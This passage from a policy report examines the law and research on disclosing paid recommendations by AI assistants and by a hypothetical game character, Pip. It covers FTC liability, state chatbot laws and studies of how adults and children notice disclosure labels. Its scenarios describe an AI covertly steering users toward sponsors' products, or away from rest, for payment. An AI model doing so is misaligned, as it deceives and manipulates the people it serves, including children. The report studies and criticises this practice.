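An assistant that favours its maker's products is harder to classify. Nobody outside the company has paid for the recommendation, and the user may see the company's name on the screen. People who ask a phone maker's assistant which phone to buy can reasonably expect it to favour that company's phones. In the closest example in the Guides, however, a trampoline manufacturer's review site is deceptive because it falsely appears independent. The result therefore depends on what users know. The company should disclose the tie if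 the assistant recommends a speaker sold under a brand that few people associate with the company, or if the company advertises the assistant as impartial.

Unpaid praise needs no label under the Guides. Someone who buys a new dog food with their own money and praises it online is not an endorser, because the message cannot be attributed to the manufacturer. A model that mentions a famous drink because the brand was common in its training data is in a similar position. But Pip's praise becomes an endorsement if the drink company uses it in its own advertising, just as the dog owner's review does if the manufacturer features it on its homepage. The position may also change if the developer notices the free mentions and leaves them in while negotiating a deal, since possible payment can be a material connection.

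### Who would be liable

Nobody can sue Pip, so the FTC would have to proceed against one or more of the companies behind the recommendation. The table shows each company's probable legal position if the recommendation were deceptive.

| Recommendation | Sponsor or seller | Developer or operator | Platform | Model maker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pip, paid per mention | Yes | Yes | Only if it took part | Unlikely |
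| Pip, selling the developer's items | Same company as the developer | Yes | Only if it took part | Unlikely |
| Assistant earning commission | Yes | Yes | Only if it took part | Only if it is also the operator |
| Assistant favouring its maker's products | Same company as the operator | Yes | Only if it took part | Only if it is also the operator |
| Unpaid praise | Only if it reuses the praise | No | No | No |

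The sponsor has the widest legal exposure. Under the FTC's Guides, an advertiser can be liable for an endorser's misleading or unsupported statements and for undisclosed connections, even when the endorser is not liable. If Pip improvises a claim that the drink sharpens reflexes, the drink company may be liable even though no person wrote the claim. The FTC advises advertisers to instruct their endorsers, monitor them and correct failures. That means reading a few posts a week for a human influencer, but for Pip it would mean testing the character before launch and checking a sample of conversations afterwards. Good monitoring lowers the risk of a case but does not give the sponsor immunity.

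The developer takes the place of the endorser, since it writes Pip's instructions and collects the money. Like advertising agencies and other intermediaries, it could also be liable for helping to spread endorsements that it knows or should know lack a disclosure. It would struggle to blame the model for omitting the disclosure, because the tests described earlier have made that behaviour public.

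A platform such as *Roblox* is less directly involved in the recommendation. It would face more legal risk if it arranged the sponsorship, took a share of the payment or supplied a sales script. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act also protects platforms from many claims over content that others create.

The company that supplies the underlying model is the least likely target if it knows nothing about the deal. The FTC has recently moved away from holding toolmakers responsible for what customers might do. JD Supra's *FTC Reverses Rytr Consent Order Amid Push for Federal AI Standards* reports that the agency withdrew its order against an AI writing service after deciding that potential misuse did not justify the order without evidence of fraud or real harm. When the model maker also runs the assistant and sells the advertising, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT, it is liable as the operator.

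### State laws on chatbots

States also enforce their own consumer protection laws, many of them modelled on Section 5, and a few have written rules specifically for chatbots. Utah's H.B. 452, passed in 2025, prohibits mental health chatbots from advertising a product in a conversation unless they clearly identify the advertisement and disclose any sponsorship or business tie behind it. The law applies to chatbots that hold conversations like those a person might have with a therapist and that users would reasonably believe can help with a mental health condition.

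Utah also bars the supplier from using what a person types to decide whether to show an ad, which product to advertise or how to present it, except when deciding whether to advertise the chatbot itself. The chatbot may still suggest seeing a licensed professional. Each violation can cost up to $2,500. ChatGPT normally chooses ads based partly on the current conversation, which would be unlawful in a product that Utah classed as a mental health chatbot. The law clearly doesn't cover Pip, but it might cover a companion app that offers comfort to anxious users.

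Other state laws concern whether people know that they are talking to a machine. Since 2019, California has prohibited using a bot online to mislead people about its artificial identity in order to deceive them into buying something. A company that discloses the bot is not liable. In 2025, Maine passed a similar rule for chatbots used in trade. California's law on companion chatbots, S.B. 243, took effect in January 2026. Operators must notify users that a companion is not human wherever a reasonable person might think it is. They must also remind users they know to be minors of this at least every three hours.

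S.B. 243 exempts a game character only if it sticks to the game and cannot hold a conversation about unrelated subjects. A developer who lets Pip discuss a real drink, and from there the player's sleep and stress, could lose that exemption. Since June 2026, New York has required advertisers to disclose when they knowingly use an AI-generated performer that looks like a real human in an advertisement. That requirement probably would not apply to a cartoon shopkeeper.

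A player would not learn about the drink company from any of these identity notices. Most players already know that Pip is an AI, but to discount its recommendation they need to know who pays for its opinions. Saying "I am an AI" might even lead some players to trust the recommendation more, because they assume that software has nothing to gain from a sale. A developer could comply with California's rules on bots and still deceive players under Section 5.

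### The FTC's July 2026 proposal

On 1 July 2026 the FTC released a draft of its *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), which deals with how companies steer their AI systems. President Trump had ordered such a statement in December 2025, and Tech Policy Press' *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction* notes that it arrived almost four months late. The draft appeared in the Federal Register on 7 July, and comments closed on 31 July. The FTC is not known to have adopted a final version since. Even a final version would only be guidance on how the agency reads Section 5.

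According to Frankfurt Kurnit's *FTC Seeks Comment on AI Accuracy Policy Statement* (2026), the FTC thinks AI companies' marketing has led consumers to expect the best answer that technology and resources allow. A company that deliberately pursues some other goal without telling users may therefore deceive them. Ordinary model errors do not count as deception. The company can avoid liability by disclosing the goal, but a notice in the terms of service is not enough. The further the system departs from what users expect, the more prominent and persistent the notice must be.

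The FTC presents its proposal to the public in mainly political terms. Its press release (FTC, 2026) refers to "undisclosed ideological objectives" and criticizes Colorado's AI law, which the state had by then repealed and replaced. The proposal's central test extends beyond politics. According to the Cato Institute, a think tank that criticizes the proposal, the test covers companies that steer outputs "toward unexpected objectives" and away from what users want or reasonably expect. Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026) also treats ideology as only one kind of undisclosed objective.

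Paid steering easily meets that test. Selling a sponsor's flights is an objective the traveller did not set and would not expect, and the company's reason for pursuing it makes no legal difference. Sayyed argues that if undisclosed steering is deceptive, it is deceptive whatever its purpose. He also complains that the FTC has not explained which hidden objectives go against users' expectations. Payment is one of the easier cases, since the agency has for decades treated it as something people want to know about.

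The constitutional objections are also weaker when the disclosure is about payment. In *Comments of Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future* (2026), those two groups and EFF ask the FTC to withdraw the draft because it would make a government agency the judge of which answers are accurate. The attorneys general of 20 states and the District of Columbia also oppose it, partly because they reject the premise that AI outputs are inherently neutral (State Attorneys General, 2026). But ICLE, a law and economics research centre that shares the free speech concerns, points out that courts give advertising less protection than other speech. A rule requiring an assistant to reveal its sponsor would not make the FTC decide whether the recommended tent was good.

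ICLE also doubts that companies promise as much as the FTC supposes, since their terms warn users that answers may be wrong. But those warnings are about mistakes, and a user who checks the tent's price and weight will find both correct and still not learn that a sponsor paid for the recommendation.

The proposal would be less useful against Pip because it rests on a company's promise of good answers, and a developer who advertises a fantasy game has promised entertainment. Spencer Fane's *FTC Proposes New Policy on AI Accuracy* notes that the draft accepts intentionally inaccurate output when users ask for it in creative or entertainment settings. That exception would allow a shopkeeper to lie about dragons. It shouldn't extend to recommending a real drink for money, but the FTC would do better to rely on the 2015 statement and the Endorsement Guides for such recommendations.

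The draft could add most when Pip never names the sponsor. The Guides define "product" broadly enough to include a whole industry, so they may already cover a company paying for Pip to praise caffeinated drinks in general. They are a poor fit when the company pays for Pip to stop suggesting sleep, because that omission contains no message for players to mistake for Pip's opinion. A test based on the system's undisclosed objective would apply to both cases.

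## How people notice and use a disclosure, on a page and inside a game

Even a disclosure that meets the FTC's standard helps players only if they notice it, understand it and think differently about the drink. Researchers have tested these steps mostly on adults reading articles or watching television, who could give the material most of their attention, while Pip's customers are usually busy playing a game.

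### The persuasion knowledge model

Most of this research builds on *The Persuasion Knowledge Model* (Friestad and Wright, 1994). The model's influence has grown over 30 years, according to *Thirty years of persuasion knowledge research* (Isaac and Calder, 2025). Friestad and Wright objected that earlier theories ignored what people know about persuaders' goals and tactics, and how skilfully people cope with them.

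In the model, people use three kinds of knowledge when someone tries to persuade them. Topic knowledge is about the subject, such as how much sugar is in a soft drink. Agent knowledge is about who the persuader is, human or not, and what they want. Persuasion knowledge is about persuasion itself. The teaching notes *Persuasion and attitude change* explain that it includes beliefs about marketers' goals and tactics, how those tactics affect people's minds, whether they work and whether they are fair. People use the same knowledge when they try to persuade others.

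Even a knowledgeable player can misread Pip. Suppose an adult player works in sales, knows what is in the drink and could explain why a pitch for it works best on someone who is tired. That expertise doesn't help while the player thinks the only seller is a shopkeeper in a story. The player lacks one piece of agent knowledge, that the drink company paid, and a disclosure can supply it.

Noticing a disclosure should lead to what Friestad and Wright call a change of meaning, in which people realise that someone is trying to persuade them and reinterpret what the persuader does. Pip's offer of a cold can sounds kind at first, but after the disclosure it sounds like a line that someone paid Pip to deliver to tired customers. The player might also reconsider Pip's remark last week that nobody in the village drinks water. A thirsty player who recognises the pitch can still decide that the price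 is fair and buy the drink, because coping with persuasion does not have to mean refusing it.

### Recognising an advertisement and doubting it

People can recognise an advertisement without becoming sceptical of it. A football fan knows that the logo on a team's shirt is advertising and rarely thinks about it. *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Disclosing Sponsored Content* (Eisend, van Reijmersdal and colleagues, 2020) therefore measured recognition separately from understanding. Recognition is knowing that the content is advertising, and understanding is seeing that somebody intends it to sell a product or change people's opinion of one.

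Scepticism is a further step beyond recognising an ad and understanding its purpose. Nelson and colleagues treat it as a defence that people acquire through persuasion knowledge. A player might recognise Pip's remark as an ad, understand that the company wants to sell drinks, and still believe the drink helps with tiredness because Pip has always given good advice. Researchers who only ask players whether they saw an ad would count this player as a success.

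### Labels on articles and television

*Going Native* (Wojdynski and Evans, 2016) tested how the wording and position of a label affect whether readers recognise native advertising. In the first experiment, people read two online stories, one editorial and one paid for. Brandknew's *Consumers Can’t Tell Native Ads From Editorial Content* reports that the ad had 12 versions, which combined four label wordings with three positions: above, within or below the article.

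Fewer than one in ten readers in that experiment recognised the paid article as advertising. Readers were seven times more likely to recognise it when the label was "advertising" or "sponsored content" than when it was "brand voice" or "presented by", according to the trade site Netimperative. If half the readers saw one of the clearer labels, these figures imply that at most 17.5% of them recognised the article as advertising, compared with at most 2.5% of those who saw a vaguer label.

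Labels in the middle or at the bottom of the article led to more recognition than labels at the top, where publishers usually put them. Wojdynski and Evans used eye tracking in a second experiment. Netimperative reports that 40% of readers saw the label at the top, 90% in the middle and 60% at the bottom. It also reports that the middle label was in an outlined box, which may have attracted attention too. Position affected recognition partly by affecting whether people looked at the label.

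Readers need to understand a label as well as notice it. Amazeen and Wojdynski (2017) note that many people who notice the word "sponsored" do not understand that it means paid advertising. Some may think that a company supported the article without influencing it, as a bank might support a concert. The word is even more ambiguous in a game, because a player could think a company sponsors the tournament, the server or Pip's shop.

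Amazeen and Muddiman extended this work in *Saving Media or Trading on Trust?* and ran into the same difficulty. They had some success with inoculation, which prepares people for an attempt to persuade them. They also found that readers came to view the publisher and its credibility less favourably, especially if it was an online publisher without an established reputation. This gives Pip's developer a reason to choose a weak label. The drink company pays for the recommendation, but players who understand the disclosure may lose trust in the developer.

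Television viewers miss disclosures too. Boerman, van Reijmersdal and Neijens (2015) tracked the eye movements of 149 people watching a programme with product placement. A written notice combined with a logo was the most effective disclosure for helping viewers recognise the advertising, and a logo alone was the least effective. Viewers' attention to the disclosure and to the brand accounted for the difference. *Informing consumers about 'hidden' advertising* (Boerman and van Reijmersdal, 2016) reviewed 21 studies and found that awareness of disclosures was rather low overall. It recommends showing a disclosure for at least three seconds and explaining any logo in text.

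### The pooled experiments

Eisend and colleagues combined the results of 61 papers, based on 57 separate data sets, available by December 2019. They included only research that compared people who received a disclosure with people who did not, so they left out Wojdynski and Evans, who compared labels with one another. The table gives the average correlation between receiving a disclosure and each response. A correlation of 0 means no relationship, and a negative one means the disclosure lowered the response.

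| Response | Correlation with disclosure |
|---|---|
| Recognising the content as advertising | 0.26 |
| Understanding its persuasive intent | 0.26 |
| Resistance, such as scepticism or critical processing | 0.11 |
| Credibility of the source or message | −0.13 |
| Attitude to the brand | −0.11 |
| Intention to buy or otherwise favour the brand | −0.02 (not statistically significant) |

In two equal groups, one shown a disclosure and one not, a correlation of 0.26 would appear if 63% of the first group and 37% of the second recognised the ad. A correlation of −0.11 would appear if about 45% of the first group and 55% of the second liked the brand. Disclosure therefore affects whether people recognise advertising more than what they think of the product, and it had no detectable average effect on whether they intended to buy it.

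Eisend and colleagues then used a path model to split the link between disclosure and understanding into a direct part and an indirect part that runs through recognition. The direct link was 0.182. The indirect link was 0.075, which is the link from disclosure to recognition (0.255) multiplied by the link from recognition to understanding (0.294). Together they make 0.257, the figure in the table. Most of the increase in understanding therefore did not depend on first recognising the content as advertising, at least as the experiments measured recognition.

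In the model, people who recognised the advertising remembered the brand better (total effect 0.36) but liked it no less. Understanding the persuasive intent was associated with liking the brand less (total effect −0.33), with no improvement in memory. A small "AD" beside Pip's remark might therefore help the drink company by making players more likely to remember the brand without making them like it less.

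This part of the analysis is less certain than the averages because some links between the responses rest on only three or four results. The experimenters also randomly assigned who received a disclosure, but not who understood it, and people who already disliked a brand may have been quicker to see a sales motive.

A fall in liking is an imperfect measure of how well a disclosure protects people. Disclosure is supposed to help people give a recommendation the right weight, and most of these experiments could not determine what that weight was. People overcorrect if they reject a good drink only because its maker paid Pip. But they may use the disclosure well without changing their intention to buy, if they consider the payment and still choose the drink.

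Disclosures that used the word "advertising" had a correlation of 0.42 with recognition, compared with 0.20 for those that did not. Disclosures that mentioned persuasive intent had a correlation of 0.45 with understanding, compared with 0.20 for the rest, although the higher figure is based on only six results. Pip's developer would do better with "Paid ad: this company wants you to buy its drink" than with "Sponsored". Disclosures that named the brand also made people remember it better.

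When people learned of the sponsorship after seeing the content, the correlation with credibility was −0.42, compared with −0.01 for other disclosures. Attitudes to the brand also fell more. Part of this stronger reaction may come from feeling tricked, so it doesn't necessarily show that late disclosure is more effective. Disclosures shown during the content, as the FTC expects, had almost no effect on credibility and were associated with better memory of the brand, so a prompt notice may do the sponsor little harm.

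These comparisons are mostly between separate experiments, which may have differed in other ways. Eisend and colleagues also found that the harm to brands shrank over the years, while the effect on recognition and understanding held steady. People may have become used to labels, or companies may have become better at writing them.

### From a label to a protected player

The following numbers are invented. Suppose that 1,000 players hear Pip recommend the drink and the developer shows a label each time. Half of the players notice it, 60% of those who notice it understand it, and 40% of those who understand it adjust their judgement of the drink:

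0.50 × 0.60 × 0.40 = 0.12

The label protects 120 of the 1,000 players, or 12%. Of the other 880, 500 never noticed it, 200 noticed it but didn't understand it, and 180 understood it but judged the drink as before. The 120 also includes any players who would have been suspicious without the label. If 50 of them would have guessed that the drink company was paying, the label changed the outcome for only 70.

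If the developer moves the label so that 90% of players notice it, the share of players it protects rises to 21.6%. If clearer wording also raises understanding to 90%, the share reaches 32.4%. Even a label that everyone notices and understands would protect only 40%, because the remaining players know about the payment and don't change their minds. They may trust Pip or be too busy to think about it.

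### Busy players and convincing worlds

*Persuasion and attitude change* describes work by Campbell and Kirmani (2000), who found that how readily a persuader's motive comes to mind and how much mental capacity people have free both affect whether they infer that motive. A label can bring the sponsor's motive to mind, but reading it uses some of that capacity. A player who is watching for enemies, counting potions and thinking of a reply to Pip needs attention to read the label and more to work out what it means.

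*Identifying Manipulative Advertising Techniques in XR Through Scenario Construction* (Mhaidli and Schaub, 2021) gives two reasons, drawn from earlier research, why people may be less critical of ads in extended reality. The term covers virtual reality, in which a headset replaces the user's surroundings with a generated world, and augmented reality, which adds digital images to the real one. The demands of an interactive world may leave people with fewer mental resources for criticising an ad, and enjoyment may make them less inclined to do so.

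Headsets also create a sense of presence, which *Intriguing, Concerning, and Questioning the Impact on Immersion* (Mhaidli, Fidan and Schaub, 2025) describes as a perception in which people at some level overlook the technology behind an experience. A disclosure is meant to do nearly the opposite, by reminding the player that companies outside the game arranged what Pip is saying. A developer who wants players to forget the headset will be reluctant to show them a legal notice.

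Immersion does not always make advertising more effective, and Mhaidli and Schaub report mixed results from experiments. Berki found that flat banner ads performed better inside a virtual 3D world than on an ordinary computer screen. Leung and colleagues found that virtual reality ads did better than conventional video at first, but people's intention to buy then fell considerably. Feng and colleagues found that 360-degree video ads had no advantage over flat ones when the ad had either very little or a great deal of narrative structure. These experiments compared kinds of advertising, not kinds of disclosure. Mhaidli and Schaub wrote that researchers still had to find out, among other things, whether labels help in extended reality and what they should look like.

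For a 2025 study, Mhaidli and colleagues interviewed 22 virtual reality users recruited from Reddit forums, 14 of whom had already seen ads in VR. Many worried that ads would spoil their immersion or be unavoidable, or that advertisers would manipulate people. Some thought an ad could make a virtual place more convincing if the real place would have one. A drinks poster would fit in a virtual football stadium, and Pip's remark might fit in a game set in a modern city. Players are likely to mind promotion least when it fits the scene, but such promotion is also easy to mistake for scenery.

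### Advertising that looks like the world

Mhaidli and Schaub constructed seven scenarios of manipulative advertising from existing technology and known advertising practices. The scenarios are informed guesses about what companies could do, and they show where a label would or would not help.

In one scenario, augmented reality glasses place a sports brand's logo on the T-shirts of people walking past and cover competitors' logos. The wearer concludes that the brand is popular. A label would help by exposing a false belief about what other people are wearing, but it would have to move with each passer-by. In another scenario, the glasses detect that a man is hungry and choose a walking route past a fast food restaurant. The arrows on the pavement give correct directions, so the developer would have to disclose why the glasses chose that route. This is another case of what Qiu and Mei call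 behavioural redirection.

In a third scenario, a teenage boy's glasses infer which classmate he likes, then show him a deodorant ad with a spokesperson who looks like her. He can probably tell that it is an ad, so an "advertising" label would add little. But he doesn't know that the software picked the face by reading his messages and measuring his pupils. To understand the tactic, he would need a disclosure about how his data was used.

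In another scenario, a furniture company lets customers preview a sofa in their own living room but makes it look brighter than it is. Customers know the company wants to sell the sofa, so the commercial purpose needs no disclosure. But the company has misrepresented the sofa, and a disclosure label doesn't correct that.

Several writers expect virtual people to deliver much of this advertising. Rosenberg (2022), in *Regulation of the Metaverse*, argues that people on today's social media usually know when they are looking at an ad and can be sceptical of it. In a virtual world, they might pass a simulated person drinking a particular soft drink and assume that everyone on the street sees the same thing, even though the platform placed that person there for them alone. Rosenberg also predicts computer-generated characters that start conversations, read facial expressions and tone of voice,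 and adjust their pitch. The platform would choose each character's hair, clothes and voice to suit the person it wanted to persuade.

As evidence, Rosenberg cites a Lancaster University study in which people could not tell computer-generated faces from real ones and could find the generated faces more trustworthy. The study doesn't show that using such faces increases drink sales.

In *The Problems with Immersive Advertising* (2021), Heller and Bar-Zeev imagine a digital copy of a loved one recommending a sponsored product. They think people may find it harder to recognize advertising in immersive worlds, and they want users to know clearly when content is paid for and to be able to opt out. A label on the loved one's copy would identify the sponsor but wouldn't remove the emotional pull, as with Pip's regular customers.

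These predictions date from a time when companies expected virtual worlds to grow quickly. In 2025, Mhaidli and colleagues still described advertising in virtual reality as limited and knew of no reports of major campaigns. Earlier research, however, had found more than 87 standalone marketing experiences in two app stores. In a preliminary study of 80 mixed reality apps, Todhri (2024) found five kinds of manipulative design, including disguised ads.

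Players have also objected to advertising they could see. In June 2021 the virtual reality game *Blaston* joined a test of ads in Facebook's Oculus headsets. Its developer withdrew within five days after users complained, as Heller and Bar-Zeev recount. A developer could conclude from this that it should leave advertising out or make it less noticeable.

### Four cues for Pip

Pip's developer could disclose the payment through text, speech, a change in Pip or an interruption of the game. The table compares them.

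| Cue | Example | Research with adults | Likely weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Floating text | "Paid ad" beside Pip's words | Many tests of written labels, mostly outside games | Players overlook it during the action |
| Spoken notice | Pip or a narrator announces the payment | Few tests | Other sounds cover it |
| Changed voice or appearance | Pip puts on the sponsor's cap | Not covered by Eisend and colleagues | Players don't know what the change means |
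| Pause in play | The game stops until the player closes a notice | Related tests of warnings given in advance | It breaks immersion, and players dismiss it unread |

Floating text has the best supporting evidence, but most of that evidence comes from people who were already looking at a page or a screen of text. In a headset, text fixed to the shop wall disappears when the player turns around, while text fixed to the player's view stays visible but looks artificial. The developer should probably attach the text to Pip's face or subtitles, where players look during a conversation, and keep it there for longer than the three seconds that Boerman and van Reijmersdal recommend, since players may be looking elsewhere when it appears.

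The software also has to detect when to show the disclosure. A filter triggered by the brand's name would miss a remark that tired travellers need something cold and fizzy, or even "have a can of it", unless Pip also said the name. A permanent notice over Pip's head avoids this problem, but players may stop noticing it after the first few visits.

A spoken notice suits players who talk to Pip by voice, and the FTC expects one when the recommendation is spoken. The evidence on spoken disclosures is limited and inconsistent. Boerman and van Reijmersdal's 2016 review found no significant difference between spoken and written disclosures. Eisend and colleagues later found a correlation with recognition of 0.29 for purely visual disclosures and 0.02 for the others, but the lower figure comes from only five results. Deaf players need a visual notice, and blind players need a spoken one.

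It also matters who gives the disclosure. If a character like Pip cheerfully mentions that "my friends at the drink company" help to pay the rent, the disclosure becomes part of the character's charm. A neutral narrator would keep it separate from the sales pitch. Experiments with chatbots can test whether people give less weight to what an AI agent says after such a disclosure.

A change in Pip's voice or appearance could last exactly as long as the paid remark, and players wouldn't have to read anything. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Manipulative and Deceptive Design* encourages this kind of approach, urging organisations to design disclosures around the strengths of immersive technology. Eisend and colleagues defined disclosures as texts or pictograms, so their averages don't cover a change of voice. In the television experiment, a logo without text did worst, so the cap may not work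 well on its own. Players are used to characters in unusual hats and might not notice it as a disclosure, and it would also advertise the sponsor. The cap would work better if the developer explained it the first time and repeated a few words of text after that.

A pause is the most direct solution to divided attention, because nothing else happens while the notice is on the screen. The closest evidence is an experiment in *Investigating the effects of sponsorship and forewarning disclosures on recipients' reactance* (2020), which varied both the disclosure and an advance message meant to activate persuasion knowledge. The disclosure alone was not necessarily enough to alert people. The advance message strengthened the disclosure's effect on distrust of the branded content and, through that distrust, on reactance, the resistance people feel when they think someone is limiting their freedom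 to choose. An and Stern (2011) tested breaks in an advergame, but with children.

A developer could interrupt the game before Pip's first paid recommendation to explain the arrangement, then use short text for later ones. Stopping a battle every time Pip mentions the drink would annoy players and teach them to close the notice without reading it.

The developer is also well placed to test which cues work. It could randomly assign 5,000 adult players to one of the four cues or to a version of the game with no paid recommendation and no notice. A sixth group of 1,000 could hear the recommendation without any cue, as long as the drink was fictional and nobody could buy it. After the session, the developer would ask players whether anyone had paid Pip, what the payer wanted and how good they thought the drink was. The answers would show separately how many players noticed the cue, understood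 it and changed their judgement. Repeating the questions a month later would show whether regular customers still noticed it.

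## What children understand about advertising in games and from characters

Adults who notice a "Paid ad" label over Pip's head already know what advertising is, but Pip's game is open to all ages and some of its players are still learning. *Children's Online Safety Risks and Ethical Considerations in XR Games* (Zhang, Gui and Kou, 2026) reports that about 39% of the nearly 90 million daily players of *Roblox* in 2025 were under 13. That is roughly 35 million children. Researchers use the term "advertising literacy" for what young players are still learning, which is to recognise advertising, understand its purpose and use that understanding when judging it.

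### How advertising literacy develops

Children first learn to tell advertisements from programmes. They also come to understand selling intent, meaning that the company behind an ad wants people to buy something. Persuasive intent is harder to understand because the child has to see that the company is trying to change what people think or feel about the product. A child who understands only the selling intent behind Pip's remark knows that a company would like players to buy its drink, while one who also understands the persuasive intent sees that the company wants tired players to believe a cold can will perk them up.

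Most of what researchers know about the ages at which children understand advertising comes from television. *Children's Advertising Literacy for Advergames* (An, Jin and Park, 2014) reviews research showing that by about eight, most children can tell commercials from programmes and understand that commercials try to persuade. At the FTC's 2022 public workshop, *Protecting Kids from Stealth Advertising in Digital Media*, Liselot Hudders of Ghent University described three stages. From three to seven, children rely on what they can see and hear. They recognise a commercial by its length, its voiceover or the skip button on YouTube, and even preschoolers have a simple idea that it is selling something. Between eight and eleven, they get better at understanding bias and deception. From eleven to sixteen, they learn more about particular tactics and gain more control over their own reactions.

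Pip's remark has no standard length, announcer or skip button to mark it as advertising. Hudders found that preschoolers had difficulty recognizing advertising in influencers' videos, which also lacked the cues they use to identify television commercials.

It is hard to name an age by which most children understand that advergames are advertising. An and colleagues cite a 2005 survey of 5,200 Canadian children in which over three-quarters said that games built around products were "just games" and not "mainly advertisements". The share who were aware that the games were commercial rose from 18% in grade 4 (ages nine to ten) to only 31% in grade 11 (ages 16 to 17). *Advergames*, a University of Bath policy brief, says that children as old as 15 do not recognise these games as advertising. The survey may exaggerate the problem, since a teenager could know that a cereal company made a game and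 still think of it as mainly a game. Even so, these figures differ widely from the television research.

Recognising an ad doesn't always lead a child to think about persuasion. Eva van Reijmersdal of the University of Amsterdam told the FTC workshop that some children as old as 13 or 14 knew that something was advertising but did not think that it was meant to change their view of the brand. Researchers generally assume that adults make this connection at once.

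Age is only a rough guide to what children understand about advertising. Van Reijmersdal had interviewed 12-year-olds who insisted that an influencer would never praise sweets on camera without liking them. Other 12-year-olds, who ran YouTube channels themselves, explained that sponsors pay for a better camera. Sonia Livingstone of the London School of Economics described research in which children from poor homes understood advertising at 15 as well as children from relatively privileged homes did at 11. Jenny Radesky, a paediatrician at the University of Michigan, added that children with conditions such as ADHD or autism may find it harder to work out other people's motives, and that researchers often leave them out of studies. Pip's developer might therefore know that a player is 12 but know little about how that player will interpret a label.

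### Why recognising an ad may not help a child resist it

Lessons about advertising and labels on ads both rest on the assumption that a child who recognises an ad will resist it. Rozendaal and colleagues (2011), in *Reconsidering Advertising Literacy as a Defense Against Advertising Effects*, found no convincing evidence for this. They argued that much modern advertising works through feelings, so children give it little careful thought and are unlikely to use what they know about advertising. Even when that knowledge comes to mind, children need self-control to act on it, and the mental abilities they need to control themselves and manage their emotions are still immature.

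When Pip the shopkeeper offers a cold can in the middle of a game, a nine-year-old has to remember what an advertisement is and connect that idea to Pip's friendly remark. The child then has to care enough to question the remark, while resisting the wish for a drink. A classroom quiz would show whether the child knows what advertising is, but not whether the child can do all this during the game.

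Rozendaal and colleagues therefore proposed adding performance to the definition of advertising literacy, meaning whether children actually use their knowledge when they encounter an ad. They also proposed adding quick attitudes, such as a general distrust or dislike of advertising, which could protect a child who isn't thinking hard. Such attitudes are a cruder defence than informed judgement, because a child who dislikes all advertising will also reject good products, but they may be the more realistic goal for an eight-year-old in a busy game.

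Later research supports the point about self-control. Hoek and colleagues (2020) found that inhibitory control, the ability to stop oneself acting on impulse, is important in countering the effects of advertising. *It's Just Addictive People That Make Addictive Videos*, a paper on food promotion by YouTubers, describes a model in which children can resist such promotion only if they are aware of the advertising, understand its persuasive intent, are able to resist and want to resist. A label can make children aware of the advertising and perhaps help them understand its intent, but it can't give them the self-control to resist it.

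It may not give the child a reason to resist either. Van Reijmersdal reported that some children aged 10 to 12 found a product more attractive once they knew they were looking at advertising, because they realised that they could buy it or add it to a wish list. Such a child would find the notice over Pip's head useful for learning that the drink exists outside the game. Livingstone has found that children generally want to believe that companies have their interests at heart and are showing them things they will like.

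### What happened when researchers tested children

Advergames can change what children prefer. Harris and colleagues, in *US Food Company Branded Advergames on the Internet*, summarise an experiment by Mallinckrodt and Mizerski (2007) with a game for Froot Loops cereal. Seven- and eight-year-olds who played it showed a stronger preference for Froot Loops over other cereals than children who had played a different game, but they were no more likely to say they would ask their parents for it. According to An and colleagues, the children who understood the game's commercial purpose did not necessarily prefer the cereal less than those who didn't.

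Van Reijmersdal, Rozendaal and Buijzen got a similar result with 105 children aged 7 to 12 in *Effects of Prominence, Involvement, and Persuasion Knowledge* (2012). Making the brand more prominent in an advergame helped children remember it. Children who were more involved in the game liked the brand more because they liked the game more. Knowing who was behind the game and that it was meant to persuade did not change how they responded to the game or the brand. If this applies to Pip, liking the game could make a child like the drink more, whether or not the child realizes that somebody paid.

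An and Stern (2011), in *Mitigating the Effects of Advergames on Children*, tested an ad break, a notice telling players that the game contained commercial content. The 112 children, aged 8 to 11, either saw the notice, heard it, got both or got neither. None of the versions helped them clearly detect that the game was commercial or identify who was trying to persuade them. Yet the children who got the break wanted the product less and remembered it less well.

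The children seem to have gained some protection without learning anything, which is the reverse of what a disclosure should do. The break may have interrupted their enjoyment, so less of it carried over to how they felt about the product. A pause before Pip's recommendation might help a child in the same way, even if the child never understands the notice. But the pause would then work by making the game a little less fun, so few developers would add one voluntarily.

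Mood may also influence the effect of disclosure. *Disclosing the Persuasive Nature of Advergames* (2015) reports an experiment with 127 people in which disclosure made players remember the brand better and view both the game and the brand less favourably, but only if they were in a good mood. Players in a bad mood were already critical. It is unclear whether disclosure would also make an eight-year-old in a good mood more critical.

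An experiment with sponsored YouTube videos most clearly shows the difference between recognising an ad and wanting the product. *Disclosing Influencer Marketing on YouTube to Children* compared 50 children who saw no disclosure with 58 who saw one, though only 28 of those 58 remembered it afterwards. The table gives average scores, where a higher score means a stronger response, and the percentage of children who remembered the brand.

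| Response | No disclosure | Saw it but did not recall it | Saw and recalled it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognised the advertising | 3.55 | 4.08 | 5.13 |
| Understood its selling intent | 2.66 | 2.94 | 3.92 |
| Understood its persuasive intent | 3.31 | 3.44 | 4.46 |
| Remembered the brand | 55.8% | 66.7% | 92.9% |
| Liked the brand | 4.45 | 4.30 | 4.46 |
| Wanted the product | 3.54 | 3.23 | 3.39 |

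The children who recalled the disclosure did better on recognition and on both kinds of understanding. They liked the brand and wanted the product about as much as the other children did, and nearly all of them remembered its name. The disclosure may not explain all of their better understanding, because attentive children are more likely both to remember a disclosure and to recognize advertising. But if the disclosure had made children want the product much less, the last row should show some sign of it.

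### What a short lesson can do

An, Jin and Park tested whether teaching works better than a notice. They randomly divided 129 South Korean children aged eight and nine into two groups. One group played Co-Co's AdverSmarts for five minutes, an educational game in which the child helps a cereal brand build a website. The brand's character explains how each feature makes children like the brand, and the game ends by telling players that such games are a type of advertising. The other group played a game about the solar system. Everyone then played a short puzzle game, followed by a real advergame in which they scored points by dragging a well-known brand of ice cream into an icebox.

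Afterwards, 78.8% of the children who had received the lesson said that the ice cream game was a type of advertising, compared with 27% of the others. But the lesson had no detectable effect on what the children chose. Given a choice of snacks, 54.5% of the lesson group and 52.5% of the other group picked ice cream. When the children chose among ice creams, 18.2% of the lesson group and 19% of the other group picked the advertised brand.

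However, the groups were so small that the study could have missed a moderate effect. By a standard calculation from these figures, the lesson might have reduced the share choosing ice cream by up to 15 percentage points or raised it by up to 19. The brand was also famous, so most of the children probably already had an opinion of it. A lesson might have more effect on children's choices when they don't know the brand. As An and colleagues point out, this lesson didn't try to put children off the product.

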